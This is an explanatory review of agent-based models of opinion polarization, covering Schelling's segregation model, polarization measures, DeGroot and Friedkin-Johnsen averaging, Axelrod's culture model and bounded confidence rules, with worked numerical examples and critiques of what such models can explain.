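# Agent-based models of polarization and echo chambers: what simple decision rules can and cannot explain

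## What agent-based models of opinion are and what they try to explain

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many individuals, called agents, each follow a rule, and their interactions produce the pattern of the whole group. In a model of opinion, the agents represent people. Each one holds an opinion, meets other agents, and after a meeting may change its opinion or whom it meets next. The modeller chooses the rule and the starting opinions, runs the simulation for many rounds, and looks at the resulting population. It may have nearly reached agreement, split into two opposed camps, or undergone what modellers call fragmentation, a split into several groups that need not be extreme or opposed.

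Researchers use agent-based models of opinion to study why disagreement lasts. People who interact often tend to become more alike (assimilation), which on its own should wear away their differences. But people also seek out those who already resemble them (homophily), and some encounters push two people further apart (repulsion). In *Modeling the power of polarization* (Waldrop, 2021), the sociologist Michael Macy says that the interplay of assimilation and homophily alone can account for a striking amount of polarization. Modellers try to work out which combinations and strengths of these tendencies lead to which outcomes.

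### Agents, rules and networks

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, listed the features that distinguish agent-based models. The agents differ from one another and act without a central controller. They interact with neighbours in some space or network, and they typically apply simple rules to local information.

The decision rule specifies how an agent changes its opinion or its ties after an interaction. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, and an agent at 0.2 meets an agent at 0.8. Under a rule that moves each a quarter of the way towards the other, they end at 0.35 and 0.65. A repulsive rule of the same strength pushes them apart, to 0.05 and 0.95. A rule about ties might cut the connection and leave both opinions unchanged.

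An agent-based model must represent opinions in a format that its rules can act on. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) lists the usual ones: a yes or no, as in a referendum; a step on a survey scale; a number on a continuous line; or a list with one entry for each issue or trait. The choice affects how agents can reach agreement. Two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 can compromise at 0.5, but when one holds a yes and the other a no, they can agree only if one of them switches. None of these formats includes the reasons behind an opinion, a limitation that critics of simple rules have emphasized.

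The network determines which agents can meet. Its nodes are agents, and a tie between two of them means that one can influence the other. In the simplest case, every agent can meet every other. On a grid, agents meet only those next to them, so agents in one corner can come to agree before their opinion spreads to another. Ties can also run one way, as on platforms where a user follows an account that does not follow back. In some models only opinions change, in others only the network changes, and in others both change together.

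### Schelling's model of segregation

A group pattern can be much stronger than the individual preferences behind it. The classic demonstration is a model of housing in Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which treated a random row of 35 stars and 35 zeros as people of two colours living along a line. Each person was content with an even mix, wanting at least four of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to share their colour.

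In the random row, 26 of the 70 people had too few like neighbours to meet that demand. Working from left to right, Schelling moved each discontented person to the nearest spot where half the neighbours would be alike, inserting them between two others. Each move also changed the surroundings of people who had stayed put, so that some contented people lost a like neighbour and some discontented people gained one and no longer needed to move. After the first round, eight people were newly discontented. They moved in turn, and then everyone was content.

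By then the row consisted of six solid blocks, averaging about twelve members. Of all neighbours, 81.5% were of the same colour, although no one had asked for more than half, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour of the other colour. A row of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, but blocks formed because each move encouraged further moves. A person who leaves a mixed stretch takes a like neighbour away from those of the same colour who remain, and becomes another unlike neighbour for people of the other colour at the destination.

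Schelling then played the same game by hand on a 13-by-16 board with about 30% of the squares empty, counting the eight surrounding squares as each person's neighbourhood. Like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when everyone wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them, and by more than 4 to 1 when everyone wanted half. When people want a higher share of like neighbours, the effects compound because more people are discontented at the start, each mover ends up with more like neighbours, and each move makes more of the content people discontented.

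In one variation, Schelling gave the counters no preference about the other colour. Each needed three neighbours of its own colour, and an unlike neighbour counted the same as an empty square. The board separated about as far as it had when counters needed half their neighbours to be like them. Just over 75% of neighbours were alike, and 38% of the counters had no unlike neighbour, compared with 39% on one of the earlier boards. It would be hard to tell from the finished boards alone which preference had produced which.

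A serious objection to the model is that it leaves out institutions. Vybornova and Verma (2025), in *You Don't Have to Live Next to Me*, note that American officials used zoning rules, property appraisal, housing loans and the siting of state-sponsored housing to keep neighbourhoods apart. Those officials often defended the policies as respect for what residents wanted, so a model in which preference is the only cause comes uncomfortably close to their excuse. One of the two once asked in a university lecture whether the model could serve to play down systemic racism, and the lecturer dismissed the question with "It is simple and it works." Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, make a similar complaint about redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to whole districts because of who lived there. They add that if segregation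 seems to arise by itself, there also seems to be nothing for collective action to fix.

In the paper's opening pages, Schelling says that it omits organized discrimination and economic sorting, and concedes that individual choice might rank third behind them. Vybornova and Verma take this as an admission that individual choice causes less of the segregation, but Schelling bases the ranking on civil rights and social equity and doesn't say how much segregation each process causes. The omission is a stronger objection to teaching the model as the reason American cities are segregated than to the paper itself. In a thesis, Tsai tried to address it by keeping Schelling's preferences and adding federal redlining to the simulation as a second force.

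In Schelling's model, counters move to new neighbours but never change colour. If colour represents opinion, the model includes homophily but not influence. Most models designed to study opinion also let agents change their minds, which raises the question of how to tell whether the resulting population is polarized.

### What counts as polarization

In everyday use, "polarization" covers at least four conditions: opinions are far apart, opinions cluster around two positions, people's views on one issue predict their views on others, or opposing camps dislike each other. A population can have one of these without the others.

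Spread and peaks are the easiest to confuse, because both describe the distribution of opinion on a single question. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If five of ten people stand at −0.2 and five at +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1, everyone is 0.2 from the mean of 0, so the variance is 0.04. The variance rises to 1 if five stand at −1 and five at +1. Both groups have two equal peaks with nobody between them, so a measure based only on peaks gives them the same score.

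| Ten people | Distance between extremes | Variance | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at −0.2, five at +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | Two equal peaks |
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 2 | 1 | Two equal peaks |
| Evenly spaced from −1 to +1 | 2 | 0.41 | No peaks |
| Nine at −1, one at +1 | 2 | 0.36 | One peak and an outlier |
| All ten at +1 | 0 | 0 | One peak, at the extreme |

The variance of the evenly spaced group, which has no camps, is ten times that of the two small camps at −0.2 and +0.2. *Opinion dynamics* suggests a uniform distribution, which has a variance of one third on this scale, as a rough line between consensus and polarization. By that standard, the two small camps are close to agreement. The last row can cause confusion because psychologists speak of "group polarization" when the members of a discussion group all move further in the direction they already leaned. The members of such a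 group hold extreme opinions but agree with each other.

*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) extends this sorting to nine senses of the word. Besides spread and variance-like dispersion, they include how empty the middle is, how far apart the camps' averages lie, how closely people agree within each camp, and how equal the camps are in size. For any two of the nine, one can construct a case in which the first rises while the second stays constant or falls. Two rules that both "produce polarization" may therefore produce different things, in which case they are not competing explanations. Similarly, a claim that some change to a platform would reduce polarization means little unless the measure is specified.

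Opinions on different issues can become aligned without changing the distribution of opinion on any one of them. Suppose half of a country favours higher taxes and half favours stricter gun laws. If the two opinions are unrelated, each of the four possible combinations describes a quarter of the population, and most people agree with most others on at least one issue. If everyone who favours one also favours the other, the country consists of two blocs that disagree on both issues, though each question still splits the public in half. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States, where, according to Kwon and Martin, people have increasingly adopted political attitudes in bundles as the distance between the parties became easier to see. A model can reproduce this only if its agents hold opinions on more than one issue.

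Affective polarization, or mutual dislike, concerns feelings about people rather than positions on policy. American surveys ask respondents how warmly they feel towards each party's members. The figures that Waldrop reproduces measure affective polarization as the gap between warmth towards one's own side, which has held steady since 1980, and warmth towards the other side, which has fallen. Mehlhaff (2025), in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, estimates ideological and affective polarization separately for 92 countries over 49 years. A model that represents each agent only as a number between −1 and +1 cannot represent affective polarization, however far apart its camps end up, unless the modeller adds a variable for dislike.

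### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

An echo chamber is a set of people who hear mostly from others who share their opinion. The term describes who listens to whom, whereas polarization describes what people think. A population can be polarized without echo chambers, since opposed camps may argue with each other every day. A filter bubble is the narrower case in which a ranking algorithm selects what users see, showing them more of what they already like. People can also build an echo chamber without an algorithm, through their choice of friends and newspapers.

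A network can be divided without being an echo chamber. Two villages that seldom have contact form a segregated network, but if each holds the same mix of views, villagers still hear both sides. *Opinion dynamics* therefore measures echo chambers by the correlation between each person's opinion and the average opinion of the people they listen to. In the two villages, that correlation would be near zero.

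A simpler measure, the E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern proposed in 1988, starts from groups and counts ties. It takes the external ties, those that cross between groups, subtracts the internal ones, and divides by the total:

E-I = (cross-group ties − same-group ties) / all ties

If two of ten ties cross between groups, the index is (2 − 8) / 10 = −0.6. It runs from −1, where every tie stays inside a group, to +1, where every tie crosses. *Krackhardt’s EI-index*, an online explainer, notes that one can also compute it for a single group or person.

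The index depends on group sizes. In a population split evenly into two camps, ties formed at random give an index of about 0, so −0.6 is a clear sign of separation. If nine people in ten belong to the same camp, only about 18% of possible ties connect the two camps, so random ties already give about −0.64, and −0.6 is no evidence of homophily. Researchers must also decide where one group stops and the next begins, which is easy with party members but much harder with opinions on a continuous scale.

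### What a successful simulation proves

A rule that produces a pattern does not necessarily explain it. Epstein's slogan for this kind of research was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." By this standard, growing a pattern in a model is necessary for explaining how it arose, but not sufficient. Epstein's own example was a well-known mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern in an order that no real fern follows, placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip.

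A successful run shows that the model's agents and rule are sufficient to produce a pattern. It does not show that they are necessary, since another rule may produce the same pattern. Schelling's preference for half like neighbours and his preference for mere company, for example, do equally well. In *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein called having several rules that generate one pattern an "embarrassment of riches" and argued that new data or experiments on individuals are then needed to decide between them. In models of opinion, too, different rules can fit the same pattern in real data.

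A model can be more informative when it fails to reproduce what happened than when it succeeds. Epstein describes a simulation of the Anasazi, who farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until they abandoned it around 1300. Researchers reconstructed the valley's water, soil and droughts year by year and gave simulated households rules that responded only to that environment. The simulated population fell sharply at about the right date but never reached zero. If the reconstruction is sound, the valley could still have fed some people, and something other than subsistence, perhaps social institutions, helped drive the last of them out. This inference holds only for the rules the researchers tried, but it does narrow the range of possible explanations.

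Simulation alone cannot show whether a mechanism operated in a particular society. In *A Unified Empirical Framework to Study Segregation*, Caetano and Maheshri (2021) examined this question for Schelling's feedback, using data from the San Francisco Bay Area between 1990 and 2004. Their model of neighbourhood choice included the feedback and rival explanations, including local amenities, different responses to house prices and the cost of moving, to compare how much each contributed. The equivalent data for opinions would record what particular people thought before and after they met someone who disagreed, and whom they chose to listen to next.

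## 1956 to 1990: averaging rules and why they end in agreement

Some of the earliest agent-based models of opinion include only assimilation. In every round, each person moves to an average of their own opinion and the opinions of the people they listen to. The social psychologist John French proposed such a rule in 1956. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017), French mainly wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to control what the group ends up thinking. Dahl noted in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that French placed opinions on a single line and defined A's power over B as the greatest force A can exert on B's opinion minus the greatest resistance B can put up.

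The statistician Morris DeGroot reached a more general version in 1974 while studying how several experts, each with their own probabilities for the outcomes of an experiment, could agree on one set of probabilities. An earlier proposal had defined their consensus as the equilibrium of a betting game modelled on horse races, which meant solving an optimization problem. DeGroot's experts only have to average repeatedly, and none of them needs to know what the whole group thinks. The mathematics is the same as French's, although French was describing how people influence each other and DeGroot was recommending a procedure.

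### The DeGroot rule

Let z(t) be the list of everyone's opinions in round t. The rule is

z(t+1) = W z(t)

where W is a square table of weights with one row and one column per person. The entry w_ij, in row i and column j, is the share of person i's next opinion that comes from person j. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1. For a single person, the rule reads

z_i(t+1) = w_i1 z_1(t) + w_i2 z_2(t) + … + w_in z_n(t)

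In the earlier example, the people at 0.2 and 0.8 each moved a quarter of the way towards the other. They were applying this rule with a weight of 3/4 on their own opinion and 1/4 on the other person's. W stays fixed, so nobody becomes more stubborn or starts listening to new people.

In French's version, people give equal weight to their own opinion and every opinion they hear. The mathematician Frank Harary let the weight on a person's own opinion differ from the rest, and DeGroot allowed any weights.

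Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara follow French's version. Ben talks with both others, but Ann and Cara never talk with each other. The rows of W are then (1/2, 1/2, 0) for Ann, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for Ben and (0, 1/2, 1/2) for Cara. Ann and Ben start at 0 and Cara at 0.7.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.194 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.156 | 0.201 | 0.243 |
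| 4 | 0.178 | 0.200 | 0.222 |
| Limit | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Ann and Cara both take half of their next opinion from Ben, so the gap between them halves every round. The point where all three meet can be found from the sum 2 × Ann + 3 × Ben + 2 × Cara, which averaging doesn't change. After one round, its three terms become Ann + Ben, Ann + Ben + Cara, and Ben + Cara, which add up to the same sum. The sum starts at 1.4. Once all three hold the same opinion, it equals seven times that opinion, so they must agree on 0.2.

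The final opinion is therefore 2/7 of Ann's first opinion, 3/7 of Ben's and 2/7 of Cara's. These shares are what French meant by social power. If Ben had started at 0.7 and the other two at 0, the group would have settled on 0.3.

### When averaging produces consensus

When everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, the group reaches consensus from every starting point if and only if at least one person influences everyone else, directly or through a chain of others. French stated conditions for agreement without proof, and Harary later corrected and proved them.

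One such person is enough because their opinion spreads through the whole network. In the first round it enters the opinions of those who listen to that person, in the next round the opinions of those who listen to the listeners, and so on. Because people keep some weight on their own opinions, anyone who has taken in a share of it always retains some. In a group of n people, everyone has some of it after at most n − 1 rounds.

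If c is the smallest of these shares, everyone's opinion is now c times the influential person's old opinion, plus (1 − c) times some average of the group's old opinions. The first part is the same for everyone, so two people's opinions can differ by at most (1 − c) times the old gap between the highest and lowest opinions in the group. Because the weights never change, the gap shrinks by at least this factor every n − 1 rounds and approaches zero. In the example, everyone gives Ben a weight of at least 1/3, so each round closes at least a third of the gap.

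The size of the weights affects how quickly people agree and what they agree on, but not whether they agree. A person who gives 99% weight to their own opinion and 1% to a neighbour's still ends up agreeing with that neighbour.

If nobody's influence reaches everyone, the network contains at least two groups that ignore everyone outside. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, give the example of four people in two pairs that ignore each other. Each pair reaches agreement, but the two pairs generally settle on different opinions. Agreement can also fail when people give no weight to their own opinions. For example, two people who each adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever.

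### Abelson's puzzle

For DeGroot, agreement was the purpose of the exercise. For the psychologist Robert Abelson, who had studied a similar rule ten years earlier, it was a problem. In Abelson's model (1964), opinions change continuously instead of in rounds:

rate of change of z_i = sum over all other people j of a_ij (z_j − z_i)

Each contact moves person i's opinion towards person j's at a speed that depends on how far apart their opinions are and on the strength of the contact, a_ij. The group again ends in consensus whenever at least one person's influence reaches everyone.

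Abelson also tried a version in which the pull depends on the two people's opinions, so that someone with a distant opinion could be less persuasive than someone with a similar one. This version still ends in agreement, though Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that the result needs an assumption Abelson did not state. It is enough that the pull varies continuously with the two opinions and never falls to zero, so weak influence between people who are far apart delays agreement but does not prevent it.

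Studies of real communities in dispute had instead found opinions with two peaks, one for each camp. Since so many models ended in universal agreement, Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate" the two peaks. *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology* (Friedkin, 2015) describes Abelson's response, a simulation in which the network of influence changes as people's opinions move apart or together. Models from 1997 to 2003 used the related idea that people influence only those who are already similar to them.

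Disagreement can also last without any change to the averaging rule. Suppose Ann and Cara put all their weight on themselves while Ben keeps averaging all three opinions. Ann and Cara never move, and Ben's opinion settles halfway between theirs. Michael Taylor's extension of Abelson's model works similarly, with fixed outside sources such as mass media in place of people who never change their opinions. If every person hears from at least one source, directly or through others, the final opinions depend only on the sources and the weights, not on the starting opinions.

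Neither is a very satisfying answer. Few people ignore everyone else completely, and Ben ends up in the middle instead of in a camp.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen made stubbornness a matter of degree. In the model that Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) set out in *Social influence and opinions*, people go on listening to others but never entirely let go of their first opinion. The original version has a single pair of weights for the whole group, one for social influence and one for the circumstances that formed people's first opinions. The later and now more common version gives each person their own susceptibility a_i, a number from 0 to 1:

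z_i(t+1) = a_i × (weighted average of opinions in round t) + (1 − a_i) × z_i(0)

For the whole group, this is

z(t+1) = A W z(t) + (I − A) z(0)

Here A is a matrix with the susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal instead. If every a_i is 1, the second term vanishes, leaving the DeGroot rule. A person with a_i = 0 never changes their opinion.

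At equilibrium another round changes nothing, so z(t+1) and z(t) are the same list, z*. Substituting z* on both sides and collecting terms gives

z* = (I − AW)⁻¹ (I − A) z(0)

If all the susceptibilities are below 1, the group's opinions always converge to equilibrium. In each round, averaging cannot increase the largest distance between anyone's current opinion and their equilibrium opinion, and multiplying by the susceptibilities then reduces that distance.

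Suppose two people start with opinions of −1 and +1. In each round, each person's new opinion is half their first opinion plus half the average of the two current opinions. The average starts at 0, so the first round moves them to −0.5 and +0.5. The average is still 0, so they stay there, on opposite sides, in every later round.

The equilibrium formula gives the same answer and shows how much of each first opinion survives. In this case, it works out to

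(I − AW)⁻¹ (I − A) = rows (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4)

so each person's final opinion is three quarters their own first opinion and one quarter the other's. The share is more than a half because some of a person's first opinion also comes back through the averaging, in their own current opinion and in the other person's.

With a general susceptibility a, the same two people settle at −(1 − a) and +(1 − a). They end 0.2 apart at a = 0.9 and agree completely only at a = 1. DeGroot's consensus is therefore a limiting case, and even a slight attachment to first opinions prevents exact agreement. Friedkin and Johnsen used this to argue against sociology's long-standing division between theories of conformity and conflict. The same process of influence can produce either, depending on how varied the first opinions are and how influence is distributed.

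Hegselmann and Krause give a larger example, taken from Friedkin and Johnsen's later work, in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The one at 75 never moves, and the others keep about 20 to 30 percent of their weight on their first opinions. The four settle at about 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under the DeGroot rule with the same influence weights, everyone would end at 75. Attachment to first opinions preserves a division, but the gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks from 60 points to about 15.

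### Why neither rule can create extremes

Under both rules, no opinion can ever leave the range of the starting opinions, whatever the network or weights. To prove this, let m be the lowest starting opinion and M the highest, and suppose that in some round every opinion lies between m and M.

- Under the DeGroot rule, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of numbers that are at most M. The weights are not negative and add up to 1, so the average is at most M as well. By the same reasoning, it is at least m.
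- Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the next opinion is a_i times such an average plus (1 − a_i) times the person's first opinion. Both are at most M, so the result is at most a_i M + (1 − a_i) M = M. Again, the same reasoning shows that it is at least m.

The starting opinions lie between m and M by definition. If opinions lie in that range in one round, they also do in the next, so they stay there in every round.

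The proof depends on the two weights in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule adding up to 1, which the 1990 equations did not require. If social influence had a weight of 0.5 and first opinions a weight of 1, a group whose members all started at +1 would drift to +2, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Later researchers test and use a version that rules this out.

Stubbornness can therefore preserve disagreement but cannot create extremes. If everyone starts between −0.2 and +0.2, neither rule can explain how some people later reached −1 and +1.

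Two peaks of opinion can, however, form inside the starting range. Friedkin argued in 2015 that this answers Abelson's puzzle with a fixed network and no new kind of influence. In one simulation, 1,000 people began with opinions in a bell curve, and people near the average were the most stubborn. Those who started near the middle stayed there, while those who started far out moved a long way toward it. People from a wide band of starting positions therefore gathered at a moderate distance on either side of the middle, forming two peaks. These peaks did not appear when Friedkin made the people at the extremes the stubborn ones instead.

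By the measures of the previous section, the distribution of opinions in this population became more polarized in shape while its spread fell. Friedkin's six-person example shows the fall in spread even more clearly. Three people end at −10 and three at +10, but all six start further from zero, at −23.81, −11.63, −17.24, 58.82, 21.28 and 10.10. The simulated peaks also depend on an assumption about who is stubborn, and Friedkin concedes that no line of research in social psychology has established when such a pattern exists.

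A group's average can still move despite the limit on the range. If Ben had been the one at 0.7, the average of the three opinions would have risen from 0.233 to 0.3, because Ben has more influence than the others. In *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (1999), Friedkin argued that unequal influence regularly produces the shifts that psychologists observe in discussion groups. But the rule cannot make every member move further in the direction they already leaned, because averaging cannot make the most extreme member more extreme.

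### Early tests in small groups

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen knew of no research programme that had tested what their model implied. Friedkin and Cook's *Peer Group Influence*, a related study from the same year, compared three models of how peers affect opinions and rejected two on theoretical and empirical grounds. The third model was consistent with French's work and used the average opinion of a person's peers to estimate the peers' influence. Friedkin and Cook warned against treating that average as a group norm, because it can be calculated even when peers disagree sharply.

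Researchers then tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model directly, in the laboratory and in the field. Participants gave their opinion on an issue, discussed it in a small group and gave their opinion again. They then rated how open they had been to influence and divided that influence among the other members. The researchers put the first opinions and these ratings into the model's equations and compared the predicted final opinions with the real ones. Friedkin reports that the match across hundreds of trials gives the model substantial support. Experiments on small groups also show that opinions after a discussion usually stay within the range of opinions before it, as both averaging rules require. Other researchers have since fitted these equations to discussions among language-model agents, which are simulated people whose messages a large language model generates.

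The tests are easier to pass than a forecast because participants rated each other's influence after the discussion, when they already knew whose view they had moved towards. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

Studies of larger groups relied even more on the model. Friedkin's *Social Influence Network Theory* describes a study of 267 people in five school-board policy groups, for which the initial opinions were missing. Friedkin estimated the initial opinions of the most influential members by running the equations backwards from the opinions people held at the time of the survey. In one group, 61% preferred to fund schools strictly by pupil numbers. In the simulation, reversing one central-office official's estimated initial opinion cut that share to 6%. This shows how much one person could matter if the model is right, but it is not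 evidence for the model, because the initial opinions were estimated with the same equations.

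## 1997 to 2003: influence only between similar people

Abelson's work showed that influence can weaken with disagreement and still produce consensus, as long as it never falls to zero. From 1997, several modellers let it fall to zero. In their models, two people influence each other only if they are similar enough. Each such interaction brings them closer together, but the population can still settle into separate groups.

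### Axelrod's model of culture

In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1997) asked why any differences survive if people become more alike when they interact. He used "culture" for anything people pick up from each other, including beliefs and attitudes. An agent's culture is a list of features, such as language, religion and style of dress, and the agent has one of several possible traits for each feature. With five features and ten possible traits for each, five digits can describe a culture.

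The agents are villages on a grid, usually 10 by 10, and they start with random traits. The model then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a village at random, and then one of its neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
2. Work out their overlap, which is the share of features on which they have the same trait. The two interact with a probability equal to the overlap.
3. If they interact, the first village picks a feature on which they differ and copies the neighbour's trait.

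In one of Axelrod's starting grids, a village with the culture 82330 lies next to one with 67730. The last two of the five digits match, so the overlap is 40%, which is also the chance that the villages interact. If the first village copies its neighbour's first digit, it becomes 62330 and the overlap rises to 60%, which makes further copying more likely. Two neighbours cannot interact while they have no matching digits. Once all neighbours are either identical or completely different, nothing more can change, and each surviving culture occupies a fixed region.

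A reviewer for a political science journal recommended the paper but noted how much the rule leaves out: "No one makes choices. No one seeks to influence anyone else."

Axelrod counted the regions that remained at the end, averaging ten runs for each combination:

| | 5 traits per feature | 10 traits per feature | 15 traits per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 1.0 | 3.2 | 20.0 |
| 10 features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
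| 15 features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Axelrod called this count "polarization", but it measures fragmentation. Chance also made the count vary widely around its average. In 100 runs with five features and ten traits, the median was three regions, but 14% of runs ended with a single culture and 10% with more than six.

More traits per feature leave more cultures, but more features leave fewer, because neighbours need only one match to begin copying. With F features and q traits per feature, two random neighbours have nothing in common with probability (1 − 1/q)^F, which is 59% for five features and ten traits. Raising the number of features to 15 cuts this to 21%, while raising the number of traits to 15 instead increases it to 71%.

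Axelrod found the effect of grid size even more surprising. With five features and fifteen traits, the number of regions rose to a peak of about 23 on a 12-by-12 grid, then fell to about six at 50 by 50 and two at 100 by 100. Small grids have no room for many cultures. Large grids have room but take much longer to freeze. A 32-by-32 grid took about 10,000 events per village, and a 50-by-50 grid took 25,900. During that time, traits keep moving within each area where neighbours still have something in common. Eventually a trait reaches a border and happens to match the culture on the other side, and copying across the border can begin.

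Whether the number of regions declines with size depends on the number of traits. *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* (Lanchier, 2012) proved that, for villages along a line, when traits sufficiently outnumber features, the model freezes into many small regions whose number grows in proportion to the population.

Axelrod found only one relevant data set, a study of languages in the Solomon Islands, and it showed the opposite of the model's result. Islands under 100 square miles had a single language, and larger ones had about one more for every additional 190 square miles. Languages on large islands tend to drift apart, and large islands have more varied environments. The model includes neither factor, so the comparison doesn't show that its copying rule is wrong, but it does suggest that copying does not determine the number of languages there.

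Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, rebuilt the model from an early draft inside a larger simulation called Sugarscape. Nearly all the results matched, but on a 20-by-20 grid the new version averaged 9 regions instead of 16. The probable cause was the order in which agents acted, which the researchers had thought too minor to matter. Sugarscape gave every agent one turn before any had a second, while Axelrod's program drew an agent at random each time. When they switched Sugarscape to random draws, the difference disappeared.

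They then let the agents move. With 100 agents, five features and fifteen traits, the average number of surviving cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. When they paired agents at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended in a single culture. The diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depends on agents keeping the same few neighbours, as well as on their ignoring those who are completely different.

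### Bounded confidence

Bounded confidence models apply a similar idea to opinions on a continuous scale. Agents consider only opinions within a set distance of their own, called the confidence threshold. According to the survey *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007), two research groups independently presented such models in 2000.

In the version by Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, usually called the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step. If their opinions x and x′ differ by less than the threshold d, both move:

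new x = x + μ (x′ − x)

new x′ = x′ + μ (x − x′)

The number μ, at most 0.5, sets how far the two agents move toward each other's opinion. At 0.5 they meet in the middle. If their opinions are d or more apart, neither changes.

In the version by Hegselmann and Krause, everyone moves at the same time. Each person takes the plain average of all the opinions within a threshold ε of their own, including their own:

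x_i(t+1) = average of all x_j(t) for which |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

This is the DeGroot rule with weights that change every round, because who listens to whom depends on where the opinions now are.

Suppose six people start with opinions of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the threshold is 0.3. The lowest three are within 0.3 of each other but not of anyone else, so each moves to their average, 0.1. The highest three move to 0.9 in the same way. After this one round, the two groups are too far apart to influence each other, so neither moves again.

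With a threshold of 0.75, the same six people agree after three rounds:

| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.725 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The person at 0 still hears only the lower three in the first round, but the person at 0.2 also hears 0.8 and 0.9 and moves up to 0.4. By the second round, the people in the middle are close enough to influence those at the ends. With these starting opinions, everyone agrees after four rounds if the threshold is 0.6, the gap between 0.2 and 0.8. At any lower threshold, the two groups never influence each other.

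The difference in timing between the two models can change the result. Under the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule, with a threshold of 0.75 and μ = 0.5, the same six people can split or agree depending on who meets first. If the person at 0 first meets the one at 0.2, and the person at 0.8 then meets the one at 1, three people end up at 0.1 and three at 0.9. The two groups are now 0.8 apart, which is more than the threshold, so the split is permanent. If the people at 0.2 and 0.8 meet first, both move to 0.5, and the group then always reaches agreement as long as people keep meeting. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, chance plays no part once the starting opinions are fixed. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues suggest that simultaneous updating suits a series of meetings among experts, whereas their own rule describes chance encounters between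 two people.

### How the threshold sets the number of groups

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model with threshold d, opinions that start evenly spread from 0 to 1 end in roughly 1/(2d) groups, rounded down. Each group absorbs the opinions within about d on either side, so it takes up about 2d of the scale, and at most 1/(2d) groups fit. A threshold of 0.2 gives two large groups, and one of 0.1 gives about five. In simulations, a threshold above about 0.3 reliably produced one group, apart from a few opinions left near the ends of the scale. The value of μ mostly affected how long the groups took to form.

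Hegselmann and Krause ran their model with 625 simulated people and random starting opinions. In single runs, a threshold of 0.01 left 38 different opinions, 0.15 left two camps and 0.25 produced consensus, all within 15 rounds. The estimate for the Deffuant-Weisbuch model at 0.15 is three groups, so predicting the number of camps among real people would require knowing how they meet as well as their threshold.

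An even spread of opinions breaks up from the ends of the scale, even though a chain of people with similar opinions connects everyone at the start. People at the ends hear only opinions on one side of their own, so they move inwards and bunch up with those they meet. The bunches then outnumber the people between them and attract anyone within reach, including people nearer the middle. Eventually a gap wider than the threshold opens in the centre. The person just below the gap then hears only opinions at or below their own and can never move up, and the person just above it can never move down, so the gap can never close.

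This explanation assumes that everyone has the same threshold and keeps it. Weisbuch and colleagues gave 192 agents a threshold of 0.2 and eight a threshold of 0.4. At first the population formed two large groups, near 0.35 and 0.75, but the eight agents with the higher threshold kept interacting with both and slowly drew them together until they merged. In another experiment, agents became more certain as they heard more opinions, so their thresholds shrank. Agents who started with a threshold of 0.5, which would otherwise have produced consensus, ended up in two main groups at about 0.42 and 0.60, along with many outliers.

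The researchers had a practical case in mind, the spread of environmentally friendly farming under Europe's agricultural policy. As an example of the clustering they hoped to reproduce, they cited tenant farming contracts in Illinois and India, where the landlord's share of the crop clusters at simple fractions such as a half or a third. Bounded confidence can produce clusters, but nothing in the rule favours simple fractions, which people may choose because they are easy to agree on.

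### What random changes do to the groups

In both kinds of model, groups last because they have exactly zero influence on each other. Real people also change for reasons outside the rule, such as mishearing, experimenting or having a new idea. Modellers represent these changes as noise, meaning small random changes to opinions or traits. A reviewer had asked Axelrod to add noise. He tried, but found the results too complicated to describe coherently and left the problem to others. Axtell and colleagues had already remarked that with any rate of random change, Axelrod's model would eventually end in one culture.

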